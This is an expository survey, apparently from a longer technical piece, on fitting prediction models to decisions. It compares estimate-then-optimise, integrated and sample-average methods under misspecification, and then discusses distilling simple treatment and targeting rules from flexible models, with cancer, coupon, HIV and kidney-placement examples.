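Let demand follow an exponential distribution with mean 100, which has many quiet days and a few very busy ones. The expected cost of ordering w is

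C(w) = w − 100 + 200 e^(−w/100).

The median is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and ordering that amount costs 69.3 a day on average.

The analyst, however, models demand with a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood sets its mean to the average of past demand, which approaches 100 as records accumulate. The median of a normal distribution equals its mean, so the shop orders 100 units, at an expected cost of 73.6 a day. This is about 4.3, or 6 percent, above the lowest achievable expected cost, and more data does not remove this excess.

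With the integrated method, the analyst still uses normal distributions. A normal with mean θ leads to an order of θ, so she chooses the θ that would have cost least on past days. If demand on three days was 20, 60 and 220, maximum likelihood gives an order of 100, which would have cost an average of 80 a day. An order of 60 would have cost 66.7 a day, the lowest possible average, so she sets θ to 60. With more data, θ approaches 69.3, the best order. The sample-average method gives the same answer here because every possible order is optimal under some normal distribution.

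The model that leads to the best order describes demand badly. Its mean is 69.3 when average demand is 100, so a manager who used it as a forecast would underestimate sales by 30 percent. The fitting also leaves the standard deviation undetermined, because the spread of a normal distribution does not affect the order when the two costs are equal. If the cost of a missing unit changed to 5, the best order would be 179, and the analyst would have to refit the model. Hu and colleagues count it as an advantage of separate prediction that a decision maker can examine a real forecast and work out what would follow if the constraints changed. The lack of such a forecast is a serious drawback for someone who chose a simple model in order to read it.

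The cost of using the wrong model depends on the decision as well as on the fit. Suppose a missing unit costs 9, so that the best order is the amount that covers demand on 90 percent of days. The normal model fitted by maximum likelihood, with mean and standard deviation both 100, puts that amount at 228, while the true figure is 230. Ordering 228 units instead of 230 adds only about 0.02 to the shop's daily cost of 230. The model also assigns a 16 percent probability to negative demand, but that error does no harm in this decision.

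### When the ranking reverses

When the model class is misspecified and data are unlimited, the ranking of the three methods follows almost directly from their definitions. The sample-average method finds the best decision. The integrated method finds the best decision that any model in the class leads to. Estimate-then-optimise finds the decision that the most probable model leads to, and since that model is also in the class, its decision cannot be better than the integrated method's. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this ranking under general conditions, and also prove that it reverses when the class contains the true model and there is enough data.

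In the well-specified case, the regret of all three methods shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/n, so Elmachtoub and colleagues compare how much regret remains, using its whole distribution. They rank one method above another by stochastic dominance if, for every threshold, its regret is no more likely than the other's to exceed that threshold. In large samples, estimate-then-optimise ranks first, followed by the integrated method and then the sample-average method. This is a stronger result than a lower average, because it also rules out the possibility that the higher-ranked method does better on average but fails badly more often.

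The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a decision slightly off the best one has a regret of about half the curvature times the squared error. The method whose decisions vary least therefore has the lowest regret. If the model is correct, maximum likelihood has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples (the Cramér–Rao bound). The integrated method does not use all the information in the data, and the sample-average method uses even less, because it leaves out the restrictions that the correct model places on the decision.

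The shop shows the size of the effect. If the analyst had used exponential distributions, maximum likelihood would have led to an order of ln 2 times average past demand, with a variance of about 4,800/n. Fitting the same class to cost leads to an order equal to the median of past demand, with a variance of 10,000/n. The curvature at the best order is 0.01, which gives these approximate figures:

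| Model class and criterion | Order with unlimited data | Average regret after n days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, maximum likelihood | 100 | 4.26 + 37/n | 4.63 |
| Normal, fitted to cost | 69.3 | 50/n | 0.50 |
| Exponential, fitted to cost | 69.3 | 50/n | 0.50 |
| Exponential, maximum likelihood | 69.3 | 24/n | 0.24 |

After 100 days, refitting the wrong model to the decision removes nearly nine tenths of its regret. The right model, fitted in the ordinary way, has half as much regret as the refitted wrong model.

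Elmachtoub and colleagues tested their results on simulated stock orders for five products. Demand for product j was normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1, and each unit short cost five times as much as an unsold one. In the models, mean demand was jθ, with the same unknown θ for every product. With the correct standard deviation and 10 to 50 past observations, estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret and the sample-average method the highest. When the model's standard deviations were set to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking reversed.

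Simple arithmetic explains the reversal. At these costs, the best order is about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. A model that puts the standard deviation for product 1 at 5 therefore makes the shop order almost four units too many of it, though the order for product 5 is right. The integrated method can compensate by lowering θ, but this cuts the order for product 5 five times as much as the order for product 1, so it corrects only part of the error. The sample-average method avoids this problem because it sets each order separately.

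The ranking also reversed when the shop had limited capacity, when demand depended on two features, and when the task was to divide money between investments. In a further simulation, Elmachtoub and colleagues gradually moved the assumed standard deviations from the correct values to the wrong ones. The ranking also changed gradually, and the regret of both model-based methods stopped falling as the sample grew. These simulations confirm the theory, but they are weak evidence of how often the reversal matters in practice, because the designers chose errors in the spread, which directly affect the shop's order.

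### Models that are slightly wrong

In theory, with unlimited data, even the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking in favour of fitting to cost, and practically every simple model is at least slightly misspecified. With finite data, however, the size of the misspecification matters.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, split regret into a constant, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. They prove that the integrated method is never worse on the constant or the 1/√n part, which they call its double benefit. In the shop example, the constant is 4.26 for the normal model fitted by maximum likelihood and zero for the one fitted to cost. At an order of 100, the cost curve slopes upwards by 0.26 per unit, so chance variation in the estimated mean moves the regret up or down by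 about 26/√n, or 2.6 after 100 days. At 69.3 the curve is flat and this variation disappears. Either method may be better on the 1/n part. If the model is nearly correct, the constant and the 1/√n part are negligible, and estimate-then-optimise can produce fewer very large regrets.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study the case in between, where misspecification and sampling cause about the same amount of error. Expected regret then has two parts, one from bias in the decision and one from its variance. The sample-average method has the lowest bias and the highest variance, estimate-then-optimise has the opposite, and the integrated method lies between them on both. No ranking of the three by total regret holds in general. In their simulated stock-ordering problem, estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret when misspecification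 was mild, the sample-average method when it was severe, and the integrated method when the two kinds of error were balanced.

They also find that some kinds of misspecification have almost no effect on the decision. If the true distribution differs from the model in roughly the way that a small change in the parameter would alter the model, the fitting absorbs the difference. For example, suppose an analyst assumes a normal distribution with variance 1, but the true density is a normal density multiplied by 1 + tz (and cut off at zero). The true distribution is not normal for any t above zero, but the resulting bias in the decision is negligible when t is small. Detecting misspecification therefore does not establish that the decisions are bad.

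### Decisions that depend on features

So far the analyst has chosen a single decision, or one for each product. Most uses of predictive models call for a rule that bases decisions on features, and the sample-average method fails for such rules. If no two past cases have the same features, a rule can minimize average cost by assigning each past case the decision that would have been best in hindsight, whatever it assigns to new cases. The analyst therefore has to restrict the rules she considers, either to those derived from a class of models or to a class of rules she chooses directly.

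*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022) fits models to decisions that minimize a sum, such as the total travel time along a route. A model predicts the time on every road, the driver takes the route with the lowest predicted time, and the loss is how much longer that route takes than the fastest one. If a model predicts 10 and 12 minutes for two alternative roads that take 30 and 32, its squared error is 800 but its decision loss is zero. If it predicts 11 and 10 minutes for roads that take 10 and 11, its squared error is 2, but the driver loses a minute.

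This loss is hard to minimise. Most small changes in a prediction leave the route unchanged, and a few switch it abruptly, so the loss gives a fitting algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced it with SPO+, a convex loss that can be minimised efficiently. Hu and colleagues point out that SPO+ is guaranteed to lead to the best decisions only when the model class contains the truth, and in that case they expect ordinary least squares to do better anyway.

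They base that expectation on how fast regret falls. In their example with a single cut-off, they simulated samples of 32 to 2,048 cases, 500 times each. The regret of the plug-in rule fell roughly like 1/n, and that of the integrated method roughly like n^(−2/3). Their theory predicts both rates. For a well-specified class that meets the margin condition with exponent α, and under some further conditions, the plug-in bound falls like n^(−(1+α)/2) and the integrated bound like n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), up to logarithmic factors. The integrated method's regret falls more slowly because the average past cost depends only on which cases lie on each side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off between two neighbouring cases doesn't change that cost, so its position cannot be estimated any more precisely from the data, whereas least squares also uses how far each outcome lies from the line.

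When the model class is misspecified, fitting to the decision has the advantage. In the route-choice simulation where a linear plug-in rule still had clear regret, fitting the same linear model with SPO+ gave better routes. Hu and colleagues note, however, that even the best rule in a misspecified class may be poor. A flexible kernel method fitted with ordinary least squares did far better than the linear SPO+ model, and it also beat the same kernel method fitted with SPO+. For someone free to use any model, this is evidence for using a more flexible model and against using a special loss. For someone committed to a shallow tree, which is probably misspecified, Hu and colleagues see a real benefit in fitting it to the decision. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) also concludes from their work that decision-based fitting is mainly useful under misspecification.

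In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied how misspecified the model was in a simulated shipping problem with 100 routes. The cost of each route depended on 60 features through a polynomial, and every method used a linear model. As the degree of the polynomial rose from one to four, all the methods made more costly decisions, and least squares deteriorated most. A new method, which adds a penalty to prevent small changes in predicted costs from causing large changes in shipments, made the least costly decisions at degrees two to four, although its predictions were less accurate than those of SPO+.

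This comparison probably overstates how much of least squares' loss comes from misspecification. Tan and colleagues used 70 percent of the 80 past cases for fitting, which left 56 cases for 60 features. Least squares is very unstable with so few cases, even with the penalty on large coefficients that all the methods used. In a related simulation, its predictions improved substantially as the sample grew to 160, so a large part of its loss may have been estimation error. Tan and colleagues also observe that no choice of fitting criterion removes the bias that misspecification causes in the predictions themselves.

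The difference between predicting and deciding also affects which data are worth collecting. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, argues that analysts should not collect data solely where predictions are most uncertain. A very uncertain prediction may be far from any threshold, so more data would not change the action.

### Fitting the rule itself

An analyst who wants a readable decision rule can also skip the simple prediction model and search among possible rules. This approach, direct fitting, suits treatment decisions, where the data are less complete than in the shipping problem. A company can look up what any route would have cost on a past day, but a trial shows each patient's outcome under only one treatment.

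Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call their version empirical welfare maximisation. The analyst chooses a class of acceptable rules, such as "treat everyone below a certain age and a certain income". She then estimates each rule's value by averaging over the trial sample with the weighting formula that Qian and Murphy use, and adopts the rule with the highest estimate. This method doesn't need a model of outcomes, so it avoids the risk of misspecifying one. Kitagawa and Tetenov applied it to a randomised trial of job training in the United States, with rules based on years of education and previous earnings.

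The estimated values are noisy, because each rule is judged only on the people whose treatment matched it. Athey and Wager reduce the noise in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, which appeared in its final form in 2021. They give every person a score, an estimate of what treatment would do for that person:

Γᵢ = μ̂(Xᵢ, 1) − μ̂(Xᵢ, 0) + correction.

Here μ̂ is a model of outcomes fitted to data on other people. For a treated person, the correction is Y − μ̂(X, 1) divided by the probability of treatment. For an untreated person, it is minus (Y − μ̂(X, 0)) divided by the probability of no treatment. If the probabilities are correct, the correction removes the bias of μ̂ on average. If the analyst has to estimate them, the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in μ̂ and in the estimated probabilities, so it is small when both are fairly accurate. μ̂ can be as flexible as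 the analyst likes because nobody needs to read it.

A policy tree is a decision tree that ends in actions instead of predictions. It is fitted to maximise the total score of the people it treats, minus the cost of treating them. For a tree of depth two, a computer can find the best tree by trying every combination of splits. An ordinary tree-fitting program chooses one split at a time, so it can miss a good pair of splits when neither helps on its own. Exhaustive search becomes much slower with each added level, which is another practical reason to keep the tree shallow.

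Direct fitting may still depend on an outcome model when there are too many possible actions. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, study how to seat pupils in pairs. A class of 20 allows more than 650 million pairings, and past data cover almost none of them. They therefore predict which friendships would form and how these would affect the pupils, then choose the seating rule with the highest predicted benefit. If these models are wrong, bias returns, and the paper gives a bound on the resulting loss. The choice of rule also depends on what the analyst counts as a benefit. In predictions for Hungarian classrooms, a rule fitted to the number of friendships gave weaker pupils less access to high-achieving friends than random seating did, while a rule fitted to that access increased both the access and the number of friendships.

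### Which part of the loss remains

Write d* for the best possible rule, d_D for the best rule in the chosen class D, and d̂ for the rule that direct fitting selects. The regret of d̂ is then

V(d*) − V(d̂) = [ V(d*) − V(d_D) ] + [ V(d_D) − V(d̂) ]

regret = shortfall of the class + estimation term.

The estimation term arises because the analyst compares estimated values. Since d̂ has the highest estimated value in the class, it can be worse than d_D only if the estimates favoured it by mistake. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in the estimated value of any rule in D. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that, on average over samples, this term is at most of the order of

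(M/κ) √(v/n),

where M is the range of the outcomes, κ is the smallest probability of either treatment for anyone, and v is the VC dimension of the class of rules. A fourfold increase in v has to be matched by a fourfold increase in n to keep the bound where it was. Hu and colleagues prove a matching limit for their own setting: whatever the method, some problem exists on which its regret is at least proportional to the square root of complexity over n, even if the class contains the best rule.

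More data does not reduce the shortfall of the class. In the earlier example, X is uniform between −1 and 1, the treatment effect is X² and treatment costs 0.36. The best rule gains 0.117 per person over treating nobody, and direct fitting recovers only part of that gain.

| Procedure, with unlimited data | Who gets treatment | Gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to the effect, then optimised | Nobody | 0 | 0.117 |
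| Single cut-off, fitted directly | X above 0.6 (or below −0.6) | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Tree of depth two, fitted directly | X below −0.6 or above 0.6 | 0.117 | 0 |

Any straight-line model of the effect gives at most one cut-off, so the first two rows use essentially the same class of rules. Fitting to the decision recovers half the loss. The other half comes from allowing only one cut-off, so no fitting criterion can recover it. The tree has no regret because its class contains the best rule.

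With a real sample, even the tree would fall short of these figures. Suppose a fair coin decided who received treatment in the trial, outcomes have a noise variance of 1, and the analyst has a perfect outcome model to compute the scores. With 100 patients, the standard error of the best rule's estimated gain is still about 0.13, more than the gain itself, so the search could easily select a worse rule that looked better by chance. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.013, which is small enough to distinguish the best rule from treating nobody, but not from rules with slightly different cut-offs.

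Direct fitting also relies on correct estimates of value. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger, but did not record how strong patients looked, the drug will appear better than it is. The rule with the highest estimated value may then treat people whom the drug harms, and a larger sample or a wider class of rules would not correct this error.

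## Deriving a simple rule from a flexible model

In direct fitting, an analyst evaluates candidate rules against recorded outcomes, which are noisy. A flexible model can filter out some of this noise. The analyst uses it to estimate the best action for each past case, then fits a simple rule to those actions instead of to the outcomes. Computer scientists call this distillation, with the flexible model as the teacher and the simple one as the student. Once the rule has been fitted, people can apply it without the teacher.

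### The method

Shen and colleagues designed their version for yes-or-no outcomes such as survival after five years. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the outcomes. Fit a flexible model f̂ to the features, treatments and outcomes of past patients. Use it to predict each patient's chance of survival with treatment, f̂(x, 1), and without it, f̂(x, 0).
2. Choose the actions. Let c_d be the loss from a death and c_t the loss from giving the treatment, for instance through side effects. Recommend treatment if f̂(x, 1) − f̂(x, 0) is greater than c_t/c_d.
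3. Fit the rule. Choose a class of simple models, such as trees of depth two, and fit one that predicts the recommended action from the features. Treat a patient if the predicted probability of "treat" is above one half.

The ratio c_t/c_d is the decision threshold. If it is 5 percent, treatment is justified only when it raises the chance of survival by more than five percentage points. If a randomised trial of the same treatment exists, Shen and colleagues use it to choose between flexible models, preferring the one whose average treatment effect is closest to the trial's.

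Shen and colleagues' flexible model is BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), the sum of small trees that Logan and colleagues also used. Because BART is Bayesian, it yields many plausible versions of f̂. For each patient, the share of versions in which treatment has the lower loss gives the probability that treatment is the better action. Shen and colleagues fit the simple rule to these probabilities, which gives less influence to patients whose better action is uncertain. When the simple rule is a tree, it treats everyone in a final group if the group's average probability is above one half.

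This average reflects the teacher's certainty about each patient but not the size of the treatment's effect. Suppose the teacher predicts with certainty that treatment would raise survival by one percentage point for 60 patients in a group of 100 and lower it by five points for the other 40. The average is 0.6, so the rule treats everyone, and survival in the group falls by 1.4 points. A rule that weighted each patient by the size of the effect would treat nobody. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on decision trees for sequential decisions, describes a similar "imitation gap", in which the best readable policy may differ from the best black box's policy, so copying the black box can be counterproductive.

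### Simulated patients

Shen and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated scenarios from Logan and colleagues. Each patient had 12 features, and patients who stood to gain more from treatment were more likely to have received it. Shen and colleagues drew 100 samples of 1,000 patients from a population of 10,000 and derived three rules from each sample. The first used BART's predictions directly. The second used the predictions of a simple outcome model, either a tree of depth two or a logistic regression. The third, the distilled rule, came from the same simple family but was fitted to reproduce BART's recommendations. They repeated the comparison for thresholds from 0 to 100 percent.

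BART's own rule had the highest value. The distilled rule chose the right treatment about as often as BART did, had a higher value than the rule from the simple outcome model, and varied less from sample to sample. The simple outcome model's main error was missing patients who would have benefited. At high thresholds, where treatment is rarely worthwhile, the three rules performed about equally.

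The comparison between trees somewhat favors the distilled tree. An outcome tree of depth two predicts no benefit for anyone unless it uses some of its few splits on the treatment itself, and it may use others on features that affect survival under either treatment. The distilled tree can use every split to separate patients who should receive treatment from those who should not. The logistic regressions are a fairer test, because at a threshold of zero both versions treat the patients on one side of a straight boundary. Distillation also did better there. Shen and colleagues suggest that the same simple model gets better parameters when fitted to BART's fitted values because they are less noisy than the raw outcomes.

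The scenarios also suit simple rules. In seven of the eight, treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, so at a threshold of zero the best rule is to treat everybody. In three scenarios, only patients who meet two conditions benefit, and a tree of depth two can express that rule exactly. The simulation is therefore good evidence that distillation beats a simple outcome model when a good simple rule exists, but weak evidence of how much distillation loses when there isn't one.

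### Chemotherapy for colon cancer

Shen and colleagues then applied the method to 27,057 patients in the Netherlands Cancer Registry who had surgery for stage II or III colon cancer between 2006 and 2016. About 35 percent also received chemotherapy. BART predicted five-year survival from 15 features, the treatment, and the estimated probability of receiving it. The distilled rule was a tree of depth two. At thresholds below 10 percent, it split patients by whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes and, if not, by how far the tumour had grown. At 15 percent, it split them by lymph node status and age.

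| Threshold | Survival under BART's rule | Under the distilled tree | Under actual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.660 |
| 5% | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.660 |
| 10% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.660 |
| 15% | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.660 |

At the lowest threshold, the estimated gain over actual treatment is 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 950 more patients alive after five years. At 15 percent, BART's rule is slightly better than the tree derived from BART when the loss from treatment is included, with a total loss of 0.379 against 0.385. The tree does better when that loss is left out, but only because it treats more people. The reported losses imply that the tree gives chemotherapy to about 41 percent of patients and BART's rule to about 23 percent.

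All these survival figures are BART's predictions, because Shen and colleagues treat the fitted model as accurate and use it to evaluate the rules derived from it. If chemotherapy does nothing for some group of patients but BART predicts a three-point gain in survival, the rule will recommend chemotherapy for that group and the evaluation will count the three points as a real benefit. The close match between the two rules therefore shows that a small tree can reproduce BART's recommendations with almost no loss in predicted survival, but not that either rule would save lives.

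These data could easily lead to overestimates of chemotherapy's benefit, because doctors may have chosen fitter patients for it in ways the registry does not record. They gave chemotherapy to 59 percent of patients aged 50 or under but only 5 percent of those in their eighties, and the registry lacked a standard rating of general health for 66 percent of patients.

Setting some patients aside lets an analyst test a distilled tree without relying on the teacher's own estimates, though it does not correct for unrecorded differences in fitness. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2025) applied this method to a randomised trial of 1,056 patients with HIV. It used half the patients to fit a teacher and a distilled tree. In the other half, it compared treated with untreated patients within each of the tree's groups, so the effect estimates did not use the teacher's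 predictions. Combining two drugs instead of using one raised the share of patients who avoided serious decline by 13 percentage points overall. The gain was 22 to 23 points for some patients with high counts of CD8 immune cells and little earlier treatment, while lighter patients with low CD8 counts did not appear to benefit.

### A coupon rule in one sentence

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) is less favourable to distillation. The data come from an electronics and appliance retailer that mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. The outcome is December profit, which Zhang defines as 45 percent of sales minus 37 cents for each coupon mailed. A coupon is therefore profitable if it raises sales to a customer by more than 82 cents.

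Zhang calls a rule comprehensible if a sales representative could state all of it in one sentence. The sentence joins a few clauses with "and", "or" or "either but not both", and any clause may contain "not". Zhang formed the clauses by dividing each of about 150 measures of past purchases into none, low and high levels. More than six billion three-clause sentences are possible, too many to try, so Zhang used a greedy search, which finds the best single clause, keeps it, and then adds the clause that raises profit most.

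The resulting three-clause rule mails a coupon to customers who bought at least two items at Christmas over the past two years and spent less than $200 in spring. It also mails one to customers who spent a small amount during the previous year's holiday promotion. Zhang compared the rule with several black boxes, fitting each on 80 percent of the customers and estimating its profit on the remaining 20 percent.

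| Rule | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network fitted directly to profit | $3.03 |
| Neural network that predicts the coupon's effect | $2.92 |
| Three-clause sentence, fitted directly | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (a random forest for treatment effects) | $2.78 |
| Policy tree of depth two | $2.72 |
| Lasso (linear regression with few terms) | $2.70 |
| Three-clause sentence, distilled from the best network | $2.59 |
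| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

### The cost of explanation

Zhang defines the cost of explanation as the profit a firm gives up by replacing the best black box with the best sentence. The directly fitted sentence gives up 23 cents per customer, or 7.5 percent of the network's profit. It still achieves a little over 60 percent of the network's gain over mailing everyone.

These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors Zhang lists for profits in the table range from 23 to 28 cents, and Zhang reports no statistically significant difference between the network and sentences of more than three clauses. The standard error of the difference is somewhat smaller, because both rules are applied to the same customers and treat 76 percent of them alike. It is about 18 cents if the remaining customers' spending varies about as much as everyone else's. The 95 percent interval then runs from a gain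 of 12 cents for the sentence to a loss of 57 cents, so the explanation could cost nothing or more than twice the headline figure.

The choice of benchmark probably inflates the estimate. Zhang picked the most profitable of four black boxes using the same customers as in the final comparison, and a model picked this way tends to have benefited from luck. Compared with the causal forest, the one-sentence rule would have lost no profit.

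The one-sentence rule earns nearly as much as the network, but the two select quite different customers. The network mails to 18.1 percent of customers and the rule to 18.3 percent, but the rule includes only about a third of the network's choices. They agree on whether to mail for 76 percent of customers, not far above the roughly 70 percent expected from two unrelated rules that mail to the same shares of customers.

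Zhang puts the cost of explanation at 53 cents for the distilled sentence. The reported profits, $3.03 and $2.59, imply a cost of only 44 cents, or about 15 percent. Zhang does not explain the nine-cent discrepancy.

Zhang also compares the cost with the penalty for not explaining. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, and some lawyers read it as giving customers a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If a firm with 10 million customers has a 10 percent chance of being fined 20 million euros, and one euro is worth one dollar, its expected fine is $2 million. Switching to the one-sentence rule would cost it $2.3 million for one month's campaign, so on these numbers alone the firm would lose less money by breaking the law.

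That conclusion is fragile, because the two sums would be equal if the cost were 20 cents instead of 23. The calculation also compares one month's loss with one fine. With a campaign every month, the loss would be $27.6 million a year, and the result would depend on how often regulators could impose the fine. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that firms should comply, and presents the calculation partly as a tool for regulators who want to set fines high enough.

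### Why the two findings do not conflict

In a simulation, Shen and colleagues found that distillation performed better than a simple model of outcomes, which has to describe survival as well as choose treatments. Zhang found that distillation performed worse than direct fitting, which also doesn't require a simple outcome model. Both findings are consistent with direct fitting being best, distillation second and the simple outcome model last. Neither paper compares all three, so the evidence for that order is indirect.

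Zhang supports the result with a proof as well as the coupon data. Let Γᵢ be the estimated gain from mailing to customer i, computed from that customer's recorded profit. The estimated profit of a rule d in the sample is then

constant + Σ Γᵢ d(xᵢ),

where d(xᵢ) is 1 if the rule mails to the customer and 0 if not. Direct fitting chooses the sentence that makes this sum largest. By definition, no other sentence of the same length, distilled or not, can have a higher estimated profit in that sample. Zhang's version of distillation instead chooses the sentence that minimises the total of |Γᵢ| over all customers on whom it disagrees with the network. If the network mails to exactly those customers with a positive Γᵢ, every disagreement lowers profit by |Γᵢ|, and the two methods select the same sentence. Where the network is wrong about a customer, distillation penalises a sentence for being right.

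However, the proof concerns only profit in the sample, which is partly due to chance. In Zhang's results, an exhaustive search of two-clause sentences found one that earned slightly more in the sample than the greedy search's choice ($2.733 against $2.730) but less on new customers ($2.68 against $2.77). A method that fits the sample less closely can do better on new cases, which is what a teacher is supposed to achieve by removing noise.

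The coupon experiment also put distillation at a disadvantage. Zhang trained the teacher on 40 percent of the customers, fitted the distilled sentence on another 40 percent, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent, but fitted the direct sentence on the full 80 percent. Smaller samples may therefore explain some of the 21-cent difference in profit, which is in any case less than the standard error of the direct sentence's profit.

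Zhang's distillation also brings back much of the noise that Shen and colleagues' method removes, because it weights disagreements by recorded profits. Only 3.6 percent of customers bought anything in December. A buyer who spent the median amount, about $150, has a weight of about $135. A customer who bought nothing has a weight of 74 cents if they received a coupon and zero if they didn't. The choice of sentence therefore depends almost entirely on how well each candidate agrees with the network about a small number of buyers. Shen and colleagues' method uses no recorded outcomes after BART has made its recommendations. Zhang's experiment is therefore some evidence against distilling with noisy weights, but much weaker evidence against distillation in general.

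Zhang also cites the policy tree as support, classing it as a distilled causal forest and noting that it earned five cents less than the directly fitted two-clause sentence. But a policy tree maximises the sum of scores that have been corrected using recorded outcomes, so it is closer to direct fitting with help from a flexible model. The five-cent difference is also far too small to show which method is better.

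### When a teacher helps and when it hurts

Distillation replaces the noise in the outcomes with the teacher's errors, so it helps when those errors are the smaller problem. Huang and colleagues give a precise condition for a tree that has to find a cut-off. If the teacher's errors vary less than individual treatment effects do among patients with the same features, a tree fitted to the teacher's predictions locates the cut-off more reliably than even a tree fitted to the individual effects themselves, which can't be observed.

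They also derive how fast the cut-off approaches its best position. If the teacher's root mean square error is δ and there are n cases, the error in the cut-off is at most of the order of

n^(−1/3) + δ^(2/3)

when the treatment effect changes smoothly, and of the order of

1/n + δ²

when it jumps at the cut-off. The term in n would remain even if the teacher were perfect, and the term in δ is the price of an imperfect one. A jump is easier to find, so both terms shrink faster. For a misspecified teacher, δ stops falling as cases accumulate, and the guarantee on the student stops improving with it.

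Simulations by Huang and colleagues agree with the theory. They simulated 500 patients with ten features, and the true treatment effect depended on two of these features and changed in steps. They compared trees distilled from four teacher models with causal trees, single trees fitted directly to treatment effects. The causal trees often split on irrelevant features. Trees distilled from causal forests, Bayesian causal forests and boosted trees split on the right features and placed the cut-offs accurately. Trees distilled from the fourth teacher put the cut-offs in the wrong places because that model used smooth curves, which cannot follow a jump. The simulations measured whether a tree found the true groups but not how good its treatment decisions were, and step-shaped effects favour trees.

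A simple model can even outperform the flexible model it was derived from. Rehill (2024) reports in *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* that a single distilled tree beat the original causal forest in most simulations with noisy data or many correlated features. This is probably because a small tree averages over large groups of cases, which cancels some of the forest's errors when the true pattern is simple.

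A flexible model may overfit, memorising part of the noise in its training outcomes. If the analyst then trains the student on the model's predictions for those same cases, the noise passes to the student. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) identifies this as one of two ways in which distillation fails, the other being a teacher that fits too poorly. To address overfitting, the paper recommends cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a teacher trained on the others. To address a poor fit, it recommends a correction that reduces the bias in the teacher's predictions. Together the two remedies improved students' accuracy on five real datasets, by up to 4 percent on a standard measure.

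Huang and colleagues likewise use only predictions for cases outside the teacher's training data. Shen and colleagues fit their rule to BART's recommendations for the same patients they had trained it on, which leaves the rule more exposed to overfitting. Zhang's network clearly overfitted, earning $3.84 per customer on its training data and $3.03 on new customers. Fitting the distilled sentence to the network's predictions for separate customers avoided predictions based on memorised outcomes, but the sentence was still fitted to any mistakes the network made about those customers.

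Choosing a good teacher is hard because nobody observes true treatment effects. Huang and colleagues suggest refitting each candidate on many resamples of the data and picking the one whose students group the patients most consistently. In their simulations, this method would have rejected the teacher with smooth curves. They warn that it detects instability but not bias, so a teacher with the same error in every resample can pass.

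An analyst who doubts the teacher model can also fit a policy tree to scores corrected with the recorded outcomes. The correction limits the teacher's bias but adds some of the noise that pure imitation avoids.

### A comparison on health data

Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, compared distilled trees with a directly fitted causal tree on real data. The trees chose whom to target in hypothetical programmes that could remove a risk factor from up to 70 percent of the people who had it. The three experiments examined the effect of obesity on diabetes, high blood glucose on diabetes, and a history of smoking on disturbed sleep. The first two used about 750 people each and the third used 7,217. Acharva and Yener evaluated the rules on people who were not used in the fitting,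 with a separate estimate that combined predictions with recorded outcomes, instead of relying on the models from which the trees were distilled.

The table gives the estimated share of people who would avoid the bad outcome. The row for random choice is an interpolation between the reported results for treating nobody and treating everyone eligible.

| Who gets the programme | Obesity | Glucose | Smoking |
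|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.673 | 0.648 | 0.751 |
| 70 percent of those eligible, at random | 0.788 | 0.728 | 0.773 |
| Causal forest's choice | 0.786 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Tree distilled from the causal forest | 0.785 | 0.731 | 0.766 |
| Bayesian causal forest's choice | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.771 |
| Tree distilled from the Bayesian causal forest | 0.784 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| Causal tree, fitted directly | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.770 |

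Every distilled tree scored within 0.008 of its teacher. The directly fitted tree scored highest in two of the three experiments, even though Acharva and Yener allowed it only three to six final groups, compared with ten or twelve for the distilled trees. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Acharva and Yener conclude that distillation is a practical way to simplify a flexible model, but their experiments cannot settle whether distillation or direct fitting is better where targeting matters. Random choice would have done about as well as any rule in the table, including the teachers. When a programme reaches 70 percent of eligible people and nearly everyone benefits to a similar degree, it hardly matters whom it leaves out, so a student that copies its teacher imperfectly does no worse.

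The students also often ranked people differently from their teachers near the cut-off, where the budget runs out. In the smoking experiment, the causal forest and its distilled tree tended to put people close to the cut-off in opposite orders. Such disagreements change who receives the programme, but people near the cut-off have similar estimated benefits, so the average benefit falls only slightly if the teacher's estimates are right.

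## What simple rules have cost in real decisions

Donor kidneys are a harder test of simple rules than Acharva and Yener's health programmes, because the right action varies by kidney and mistakes in either direction do harm.

### Placing donor kidneys

In the United States, transplant programmes receive offers of a donated kidney in a fixed order based on their patients' priority. The kidney deteriorates while they decide, and nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 went unused. The organisation placing a kidney can depart from the order to find a taker faster, which may save the kidney but passes over patients with higher priority. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify the kidneys for which departing from the order is worthwhile.

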